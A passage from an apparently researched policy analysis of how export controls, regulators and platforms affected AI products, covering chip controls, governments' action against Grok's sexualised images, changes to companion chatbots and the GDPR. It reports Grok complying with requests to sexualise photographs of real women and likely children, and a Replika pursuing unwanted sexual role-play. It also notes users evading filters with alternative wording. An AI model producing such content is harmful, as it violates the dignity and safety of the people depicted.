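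Other events could also account for some of the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within the five weeks after the last policy event, and a popular new Chinese model would attract forks regardless of US policy. The finding on research has a similar weakness. The study compares numbers of papers instead of shares, so a general boom in Chinese AI research would produce the same pattern. Forks also measure interest in a project, so a rise in forks does not show that Chinese AI became more capable.

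### What would separate the two cases?

McGuire supports the controls, arguing that compute is America's one large advantage over China and that Huawei is falling further behind. He warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy the chips, so nobody found out whether that many would have closed the gap between Chinese and American models. CSIS is more cautious about the controls' present effect, arguing that China can already gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs. It expects the controls to hurt most around 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

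Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that better algorithms increasingly make up for missing hardware, and that smuggling is growing faster than enforcement. It also argues that getting AI into wide use matters as much as building the best model. The Internet Governance Project argues that the controls speed up the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back.

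The present lag of about six months fits all of these views. CSIS expects workarounds to succeed for now, while Chatham House expects them to keep succeeding. Tracking the lag as the compute gap grows would help distinguish between the views. If the American compute advantage doubles from 16 to 32 times, a g of 13 implies that Chinese models should fall about three more months behind. A lag that stayed at six months through several such doublings, with distillation under control, would be strong evidence that the controls fail to achieve their aim. A lag that grew in step with the compute gap would support McGuire and CSIS, but showing how much of that gap the rules had caused would still require a comparison like the one between Moonshot and Zhipu.

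The claim that the controls backfire also requires Chinese chips to gain on Nvidia's faster than they would have without the rules. Chan suggests watching models trained entirely on Chinese chips. If one came close to the best American models without copying from them, that would be strong evidence against McGuire's forecast. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Developers do not always disclose which chips they used, but outsiders may be able to find out. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading Chinese models bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which their developers could only have rented or smuggled.

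## Governments act against Grok's sexualised images, 2026

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, British and European regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the feature twice within a week. This case is easier to judge than the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, because Grok was producing hundreds of thousands of images a day, outsiders could count them, and the numbers changed within days. It is much harder to tell which of several simultaneous pressures made the company act.

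### From the first requests to the end of the blocks

Grok's account on X replies publicly when users address it. Requests to undress people in photographs grew during December 2025. They surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company that makes Grok, posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many of the dates below come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

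| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation | |
| 5 January | The UK regulator Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok; three US senators urge Apple and Google to remove the apps | Only paying users can make images with the Grok account |
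| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14–15 January | California opens an investigation; the Philippines announces a ban | The Grok account stops showing real people in revealing clothing |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |

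Malaysia's regulator had asked X for an explanation before it blocked Grok. X's replies on 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report images, and the regulator objected that they did not address the tool's design, according to the news agency Bernama. It said the block would last until X had effective safeguards. *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (Wong, 2026) reports that the regulator lifted the block two days after meeting X, once it had confirmed the extra measures. The regulator did not say what those measures were, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Indonesia accepted a written commitment from X to improve the service and obey the law, according to Republic World (2026).

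These terms are much vaguer than the nine measures that Italy's regulator published for ChatGPT. An outsider can't tell whether either country got anything beyond what X had already introduced on 14 January.

### Counting the images

The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues took these totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The totals include harmless pictures, so three organisations checked samples to estimate how many were sexualised, using AI models for much of the sorting.

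| Who counted | Period | Images checked | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexual fluids | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

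The CCDH's share is higher partly because its definition also covers men, children and ordinary swimwear. The CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of invented people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Images of invented people were probably a minority. AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of posts addressing Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that typical requests asked it to change the clothes of the person shown.

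The estimate for children is much less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and software that guesses ages from pictures adds more error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,338 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH did not apply a legal definition.

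### What the restrictions changed

Verified users made 22 per cent of the Grok account's images before X limited image generation to paying users, and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same pace and few other people subscribed, the total number of images fell by about 78 per cent. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

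The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, according to AI Forensics, from about half of its sample from late December to less than 10 per cent by 13–14 January. X did not announce its ban on revealing images of real people until 14 January, so it may have tightened its filters slightly earlier.

If the number of images fell to 22 per cent of its peak and the share showing people in minimal attire fell from 50 to 10 per cent, the account was making about 96 per cent fewer images of people in minimal attire. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as the craze faded. At the peak rate of about 490,000 images a day, the two changes together would have prevented some 234,000 minimal-attire images a day. If the rate had already fallen back to about 35,000 a day, as in the nine days before Musk's post, they would have prevented fewer than 17,000. The fall in the share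 is harder to explain by a fading craze, since AI Forensics' sample began six days before Musk's post, although many of its images may come from its last two days, when requests surged.

The changes on X did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27–28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. A fall this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that xAI had improved anything between the tests. The reporters also found that the flood of public sexualised images on X had ended.

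By April the number of images was well below January's, but NBC News still documented dozens of cases in a month, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Some users got round the filters by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes instead of bikinis. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised images of celebrities were still on the service.

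### Which pressure moved the company?

When several parties act at once, the effect of each depends on what the others would have done. Suppose a block, an investigation and a threat from an app store together cut abusive images from 100,000 a day to 10,000. If any one of them would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so each has an effect of zero. If the company would have acted only under all three, each prevented all 90,000 images a day by this measure, and the effects add up to three times the real reduction. Outside pressure could therefore have worked very well even if the result would have been the same without Malaysia's block.

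X put image-making behind a paywall before any country blocked Grok and before Ofcom or the Commission opened formal proceedings, so those actions could have caused the paywall only if X expected them. X had good reason to expect them, since Ofcom's deadline was 9 January and the Commission's spokesman had already called the images illegal, but growing news coverage that week could also have prompted the paywall. Without any pressure, X would probably have done less. Musk responded on 3 January by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content, and on the day the paywall appeared X was still offering Malaysia little more than a reporting system.

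The tighter filters came within four days of the blocks and within two days of Ofcom's investigation, so both are plausible causes. The Commission's proceedings came too late to explain them. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom could eventually fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block it in the UK. Indonesia and Malaysia had shown that governments were willing to cut off access immediately.

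Apple was also putting pressure on X and Grok at the time. It later told US senators that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after complaints and news reports, and had found both apps in breach of its rules. It rejected Grok's updates and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a version it considered substantially improved. The senators had demanded that Apple act, but it was enforcing its own rules rather than a government order. The published extracts of Apple's letter date the warning to January without giving the day, so it is unclear whether it came before or after X's changes.

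Ofcom also takes some credit for restrictions on the separate Grok service. In an October 2026 update, it says that after it engaged with xAI in January, the company blocked people from using that service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Apple had more direct power over the app, because gaps in the UK's Online Safety Act prevented Ofcom from investigating how people created illegal images there. But Apple's rules don't apply to Grok's website. Ofcom and Apple may be describing the same change, and the Reuters tests suggest it was far from complete in late January.

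Differences between countries are better evidence of the law's influence than the dates are. X's January announcement included further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". Bad publicity and Apple's rules gave X little reason to vary its product by country, so the variation suggests that the law influenced at least part of its response. Researchers could test this by sending identical requests from countries with different laws. Later, the company stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing or making pornography with Grok's image tool, which is strong evidence of Ofcom's influence. But that change was meant to protect children from pornography and did not directly address the January abuse.

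X's internal records could show what its staff were reacting to. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, but outsiders will learn from them only if the Commission publishes its findings.

### What the blocks could protect, and where users could go

A national block on Grok could do little to protect that country's residents, because someone abroad could still ask Grok to undress an Indonesian woman. Malaysia restricted Grok but not the rest of X, its communications minister told Bernama (2026), so Malaysians could still see images made abroad. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users could also get round the block with a VPN or by changing their device's DNS settings. If the blocks prevented much harm, they probably did so by putting pressure on X to change Grok everywhere. The published counts don't separate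 images by country, so they can't confirm this.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the Reuters requests, so mainstream rivals were poor substitutes for Grok. People determined to make sexualised images still had other options, including Grok's own app and specialised "nudifying" tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X extends well beyond Grok, and says X blocked the group's research into them.

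Earlier attempts to suppress these images give some reason to expect that people will get them elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) used a synthetic control to study a message board's section for sexual image requests after the passage of the Take It Down Act, a US law against such images. Most of the posts the researchers sampled asked for fake explicit images of real people. After the law passed, the number of posts rose, then returned to its earlier trend. The result had a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with the ten groups compared, so it could easily be chance.

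Users switching to other tools are unlikely to have cancelled most of the gain on X. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and its users needed no skill and no other website. Casual users are the least likely to look for a specialised tool once the easy one stops working. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse, and these users are more likely to move elsewhere. But an image made in private does less immediate damage than one posted under the victim's photograph for her followers to see.

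### The free-expression objection

Indonesians lost lawful access to Grok for 22 days and Malaysians for 12 because of what some users did with one feature. Narrower rules can also restrict lawful expression. About 6 per cent of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed public figures, a third of them politicians, and a picture of a minister in a bikini may be harassment, political mockery or both. AI Forensics wants the law to cover more than sexually explicit images, such as images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. That would protect more victims but require regulators to make more disputed judgements.

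Ofcom replies that it is "not a censor". It assesses whether a platform has suitable systems to deal with illegal content, and does not tell the platform which posts to remove. A court could order a block only if it found the block proportionate. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because a company facing a very large fine may remove lawful images to be safe.

The filters are easier to defend than the blocks. They stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothes, but left users free to criticise or ridicule those people in other ways. The images can also limit free expression, since a woman who expects to be sexualised may stop posting. If X would have introduced the same filters without the blocks, Indonesians and Malaysians lost lawful uses of Grok for very little benefit. But if the blocks brought the filters forward by even a few days near the peak,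 they may have prevented hundreds of thousands of sexualised images.

### No ruling by the end of the year

X made its main changes in the first two weeks of January, but neither big investigation had produced a ruling by the autumn. In October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. It still had to issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this during the investigation.

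On 3 December Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU could enforce its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, and she asked whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. Any influence the investigations had on X in January came from the threat of penalties, and that threat will weaken if companies learn that a ruling takes more than a year.

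## Companion chatbots changed under outside pressure, 2023 to 2026

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or mentor to one user over months or years. It mainly affects its own users, whereas most of the people in Grok's images had never used Grok. Some users may be harmed by using a companion chatbot and others by losing it, so a restriction can hurt the group it is meant to protect.

### Italy's order against Replika

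On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before acting against ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered the San Francisco company Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy who used its companion app, Replika. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites press tests in which the app gave children sexual replies. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were under age. Luka cut off access from Italy.

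At about the same time, Replikas worldwide stopped engaging in erotic role-play, a feature of the paid version, and began answering sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject". Luka had given no warning. Moderators of Replika's forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines, and users could not tell whether the change was permanent, because some of the old behaviour came back within days, according to Vice. On 24 March Luka restored the feature for users who had joined before 1 February.

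The Garante's order covered only Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). She also said that the filters were in development long before the ruling (The Decoder, *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*). The blogger giovanh (2023), though very hostile to the company, supports her on the timing, writing that Luka began filtering conversations in January.

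Luka gave the regulator a different impression. On 3 March it listed better moderation of inappropriate content among the steps it was taking to meet the Garante's requests, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). On 31 March it also listed limits on sexual conversations. But existing users had the feature back by then, so Luka was offering a ban only for new users, and the letter provides little evidence of why everyone lost the feature in February. Both accounts also suited the company. Luka wanted the Garante to lift the order, so it had a reason to present every change as a response to it. Kuyda was talking to angry customers, so she had a reason to present the decision as a matter of principle rather than a response to the threat of a fine.

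Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Luka was already planning filters and the order made it introduce them sooner or more bluntly. In that case, the order is responsible for the haste but not for the whole loss. If Luka would otherwise have left the feature alone, the order is responsible for all the distress, even though the Garante never asked for the change. Luka's internal messages from January 2023 would probably show which explanation is right.

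The order's effect on age checks is clearer. The Garante found that Luka had no age checks before 2 February 2023 and introduced them afterwards. In June 2023 it agreed to suspend the order if Luka took measures that included adding an age gate and a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately trying again with a new date of birth. These checks were still easy to get round in April 2025. A child could avoid the waiting period by using a browser's private mode and a different email address. One who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep the account. The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI*, and Luka appealed. The size of the benefit is unknown without a count of the children the gate turned away.

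### How badly did users take it?

The main evidence on the harm comes from De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the emotions in them. They attribute the removal to the Italian order, but their findings about users do not depend on that being true.

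| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points after subtracting the change over the same weeks of 2022 to account for seasonal patterns. The rise was large compared with the usual day-to-day variation, and it lasted for most of February, when the data end. It is hard to explain by anything other than the update.

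The software's labels are less reliable than the timing. Two of the authors read 100 posts that it had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 of them because of changes to the user's Replika. They also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, of which 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles and 32 blamed the changes.

These posts cannot show what share of users suffered. Luka claimed 2 million users, so fewer than two in a thousand wrote any of the posts. People with a complaint had a new reason to post and indifferent people did not, so the share of negative posts could have risen without any regular poster becoming unhappier. But many distressed people never write about it in public. The 63 posts about mental health could come from a few dozen people in crisis or reflect many thousands. Following only the accounts that posted in both months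 would remove some of this bias, but estimating a rate for all users would require surveying a random sample.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran surveys and experiments. In a survey of 101 people from the Reddit forums, users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, out of 100. Replika scored 64, against 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing a favourite app.

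In the most useful experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others that it was unchanged. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. The average mourning scores were:

| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

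The option to return reduced mourning for a cold companion by about a quarter, but mourning stayed well above the level for an unchanged one. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the scenarios caused the differences in responses. But participants were only predicting their feelings, and the description they read strongly implied that they had lost something. The experiment also did not measure mental health, so the evidence for that effect still comes from the Reddit posts.

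### Character.AI stops under-18s from chatting

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters and talk to them, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), and lawmakers were also putting pressure on it (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*). Character.AI made the change itself, so this was an outside intervention only to the extent that the pressure caused it.

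Character.AI gave its users much more warning than Luka had. Teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and the limit was to shrink until the ban took effect. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*.

No public study appears to have examined what happened after the ban, so nobody outside the company can say how many teenagers stopped using companion chatbots, how many moved to another app, or whether they felt better or worse. Simply comparing usage before and after the ban would be misleading, because Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures. A teenager who moved to a less careful app would also count as a success.

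Errors in the age check matter too. Character.AI built a model that estimates users' ages from their interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 per cent of 20 million users are under 18, and the model catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. Although these error rates sound low, the model would miss 200,000 minors. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults.

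The age limit creates a good natural experiment. People who turned 18 shortly before 25 November kept their access, while people a few weeks younger lost it, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. A researcher who surveyed both in December could compare their loneliness, sleep and use of other chatbots. The comparison would understate the ban's effect if many of the younger group had lied about their age. The results would also apply only to people near 18, because a 13-year-old might react quite differently.

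### Losing GPT-4o

No government ordered OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, so the case helps separate the harm of losing a chatbot from the question of who took it away. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored the old model for paying users after protests, and ended developers' access in February 2026.

Users described this loss much as Replika's users had. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, one user believed that their companion, Rui, could not exist without GPT-4o. Others said that the model had calmed them when they were depressed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examines Japanese and English comments on the switch, quotes one user who had cried all morning and another who simply found that the new model reasoned worse, so not everyone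 who wanted GPT-4o back was grieving.

These studies also rely on people who chose to comment, so they cannot show how common the distress was. They suggest that users can grieve for a chatbot whether or not a regulator was involved, which is a reason not to count such grief as a harm specific to government action. Companies retire models regularly, so even without an order, users would seldom keep their companion for good. If an order removes a chatbot six months before its maker would have, users lose those six months and may suffer extra distress from the way it was removed.

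The strength of the protests is not a good measure of how much people benefited from the model either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a harmful chatbot could produce a larger protest than a helpful one. But people also protest when they lose something that helped them, so the number of angry posts doesn't show whether a chatbot was helping or harming its users.

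### Is it worse to keep the chatbot or to lose it?

The evidence that companion chatbots harm people is no more representative than the evidence that losing them harms people. Lawsuits, like crisis posts, describe the worst cases. The Garante's 2025 decision refers to foreign media reports of self-harm associated with Replika. Vice found users whose Replikas had sent them unwanted sexual messages, including one man whose Replika tried to role-play a rape after he had told it to stop. These accounts are serious, but they don't show how common such harm is.

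Some users also benefit. De Freitas and colleagues cite experimental evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, and a study of students that linked Replika to fewer suicidal thoughts. They criticise research on emotional dependence because it doesn't show whether the apps made people unwell or attracted people who were already unwell. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to users' reports that an app helped them.

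Even with good rates, whether withdrawing a chatbot does more harm than keeping it would depend on the period measured. Withdrawal mostly hurts people once, while harm from continued use builds up. Suppose that withdrawing a chatbot from 100,000 users distresses 5 per cent of them for two months, which makes 10,000 person-months of distress. If the chatbot is making another 1 per cent of users equally distressed at any given time, keeping it adds 1,000 person-months every month. The totals are equal after ten months, and beyond that keeping the chatbot does more harm. If it also makes 1 per cent of users happier by the same amount, the two effects of use cancel out and withdrawal does more harm over any period.

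Suppose instead that nobody benefits from the chatbot and its maker would have retired it after six months anyway. Users would then suffer the 10,000 person-months of distress with or without an order, and withdrawing the chatbot early would prevent 6,000 person-months of harm. A planned retirement can strengthen the case for an order, because the order changes only when users lose the chatbot. This doesn't hold if a hurried order causes much more distress than a planned retirement would.

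### Notice, and which users count

In the same example, a month's notice would add another 1,000 person-months of harm from use. Notice would be worth giving if it reduced the distress of withdrawal by more than a tenth, but nobody has tested whether it does. The Replika experiment tested an option to return, not advance notice. Comparing Character.AI with Replika can't show what notice achieved either, because their users differ in too many ways.

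Advance notice gives people time to prepare, though it may not spare them the loss. Dazed describes a man called Felix who learned that his companion's app was closing and copied her personality into another app. He felt at first that he had rescued her, but later that "her soul was absent". A developer could test whether longer notice helps by giving randomly chosen groups of users different amounts of notice before it retired a model, then asking all of them some months later how they were doing. Even a week's notice could be too long if a chatbot is encouraging children to hurt themselves.

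Much of the disagreement about Replika comes from focusing on different users. The Garante was mainly concerned about children, who should not have been on the app, while most of the posts about heartbreak came from people mourning a feature sold to adults. Both sides rarely mention future users. Someone who joined Replika after the change never had an erotic companion to lose, but might have become attached to one if the feature had stayed, which could have helped or harmed them.

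Luka eventually restored the feature only for people who had joined before February 2023, which ended the loss for existing users and prevented new users from forming the same attachment. A regulator could ask for this policy from the start, but it would have to check the ages of existing users first, or children already on the app would keep their access too.

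## European data and AI law

The orders against ChatGPT, Replika and Grok each concerned one product. A general law binds many companies and stays in force, so its effects could be much larger, but it leaves fewer unaffected companies for comparison. Two such EU laws matter for AI. The GDPR, the privacy law behind Italy's orders, has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, enacted in June 2024, regulates AI directly, but most of its duties took effect recently or have not yet started, so people who want to predict its effects turn to research on the GDPR.

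Both laws apply to foreign companies that serve Europeans and set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover. They also leave important details open. The GDPR, for example, requires "appropriate" security measures, and a small company may struggle to tell whether its own qualify.

The analogy between the GDPR and the AI Act is weaker for the companies that train frontier models. The GDPR affected more than 20 million firms, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind a small group of developers. The GDPR also made it more expensive to hold personal data, which almost every business does. Although a study of small app developers may help predict how the AI Act will affect a start-up selling recruitment software, it's a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google will respond.

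### A lost generation of apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 per cent.

The apps that developers never launched matter more to users than the ones they withdrew. Developers mostly withdraw apps that few people use, but they can't easily tell which new apps will succeed. Suppose 10 of every 100 new apps would become popular, and developers launch only half as many. Users would lose none of the popular apps if developers could identify them in advance, but about five of the ten if developers had no idea which they were. Janßen and colleagues found something close to the second case, since the number of new apps reaching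 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 per cent.

These estimates come from comparing the store before and after the law. The GDPR covers any app that processes Europeans' personal data, wherever the developer is, so unaffected apps were hard to find for comparison.

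Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the missing third of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them for newer versions of Android, its first large clear-out in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million were gone by the end of April. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar drop.

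The Oxford criticism weakens the finding on exits more than the finding on new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But entry began to fall before the GDPR applied, which could be because the app market was filling up or because developers saw the law coming.

A survey of 650 German app developers gives some direct evidence that the law had an effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares may be too low because developers who had left the market could not answer. Even so, they are more consistent with a moderate effect on app exits than with the loss of a third of all apps.

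### Investors and start-ups

Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in similar companies in the United States and elsewhere. Using a difference-in-differences method, they estimated that the GDPR reduced the monthly number of EU deals by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that relied more on data. This larger fall strengthens the case that the GDPR was responsible, because a general slump in Europe would not obviously hit those companies hardest.

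The size of the effect is less certain because investors can move their money. Suppose Europe and the United States would each have had 100 deals a month without the law, and the law moves 10 deals from Europe to the United States, leaving Europe with 90 and the United States with 110. Difference-in-differences would then estimate a loss of 20 deals, twice what Europe actually lost.

A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated investors by where they were based. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent relative to deals in US companies. The fall among EU investors was 12.98 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Deals involving both groups became about 37 per cent more likely, mainly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. Some of the American money missing from the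 first figure may therefore have reached Europe through European-led deals.

Counting deals also doesn't show what Europe lost, because some of the missing start-ups might have been useful, while others might have made their money from data that people didn't want to share. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, warn that their results are hard to generalise even to other privacy laws, such as California's, which lets companies collect data unless the customer objects. They also point out that each country may gain investment by having weaker rules than its neighbours, even if everyone would be better off under strict rules worldwide. If so, some of the investment Europe lost went to other countries, and a study of Europe alone would overstate the harm to the world.

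### Less data, at what price?

Demirer and colleagues measured the behaviour that the GDPR was meant to change, using a cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they used from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, EU firms were storing 26 per cent less data and using 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms, after allowing for earlier differences. Excluding firms that used several cloud providers gave similar results, so EU firms had probably not just moved their data elsewhere.

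To convert these changes into costs, Demirer and colleagues treated the law as a tax on data. They first estimated how readily firms replace data with computing when relative prices change. Their elasticity of substitution was between 0.32 and 0.44, which means that if data becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce their ratio of data to computing by only about 3 to 4 per cent. They then worked out how large a tax would explain the changes in firms' behaviour. The average was 22.4 per cent, but data is such a small part of most firms' spending that total production costs hardly rose:

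| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

One study of the GDPR found a 26 per cent fall in data storage and a 0.08 per cent rise in manufacturers' costs, so opponents and supporters of the law can each quote it accurately. Across the industries studied, the extra cost comes to €18.1 billion a year. This figure covers only costs that vary with output and leaves out any harm to innovation. The study also excludes multinationals, which hold a lot of data and may have responded differently.

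### Why the benefits are harder to find

The fall in storage hurts firms that wanted the data, but it is also some of the best evidence of a benefit, because the GDPR requires companies to collect and keep less. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of GDPR studies, treats the fall as an objective improvement in privacy. How much people gained depends on what the firms stopped storing, which the cloud records don't show.

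Online tracking also fell briefly. Several studies in Johnson's review found that websites used fewer outside technology companies, or fewer of those companies' tracking cookies, in May 2018, then returned to their old levels within a few months. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020. Websites had a strong reason to keep tracking visitors, since some research finds that advertisements sell for twice as much when a cookie identifies the visitor across sites. Even after the return to old levels, there may have been less tracking than there would have been without the GDPR, if the tracking industry was growing anyway.

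Researchers can find records of deals, apps and revenue, but no database lists the frauds and embarrassments that people avoided because a company deleted their data. Reported data breaches are an unreliable substitute, because the GDPR requires companies to report them, so the count could rise while the true number falls. The law can also remove evidence that researchers need. Website visits and sales recorded by Adobe's analytics service fell by about 12 per cent after the GDPR, which may reflect both lost business and visitors who refused to let Adobe record them.

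Before the GDPR applied, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of its rights. Johnson reports that the answers added up to €6.50 per person per month. The €18.1 billion annual cost is about €3.35 a month for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, so on these figures the benefit is nearly twice the cost. But Polish students answering a hypothetical question may not represent Europeans in general, and if the costs missing from the €18.1 billion are as large as those included, the benefit no longer exceeds the cost.

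### When the comparison group changes too

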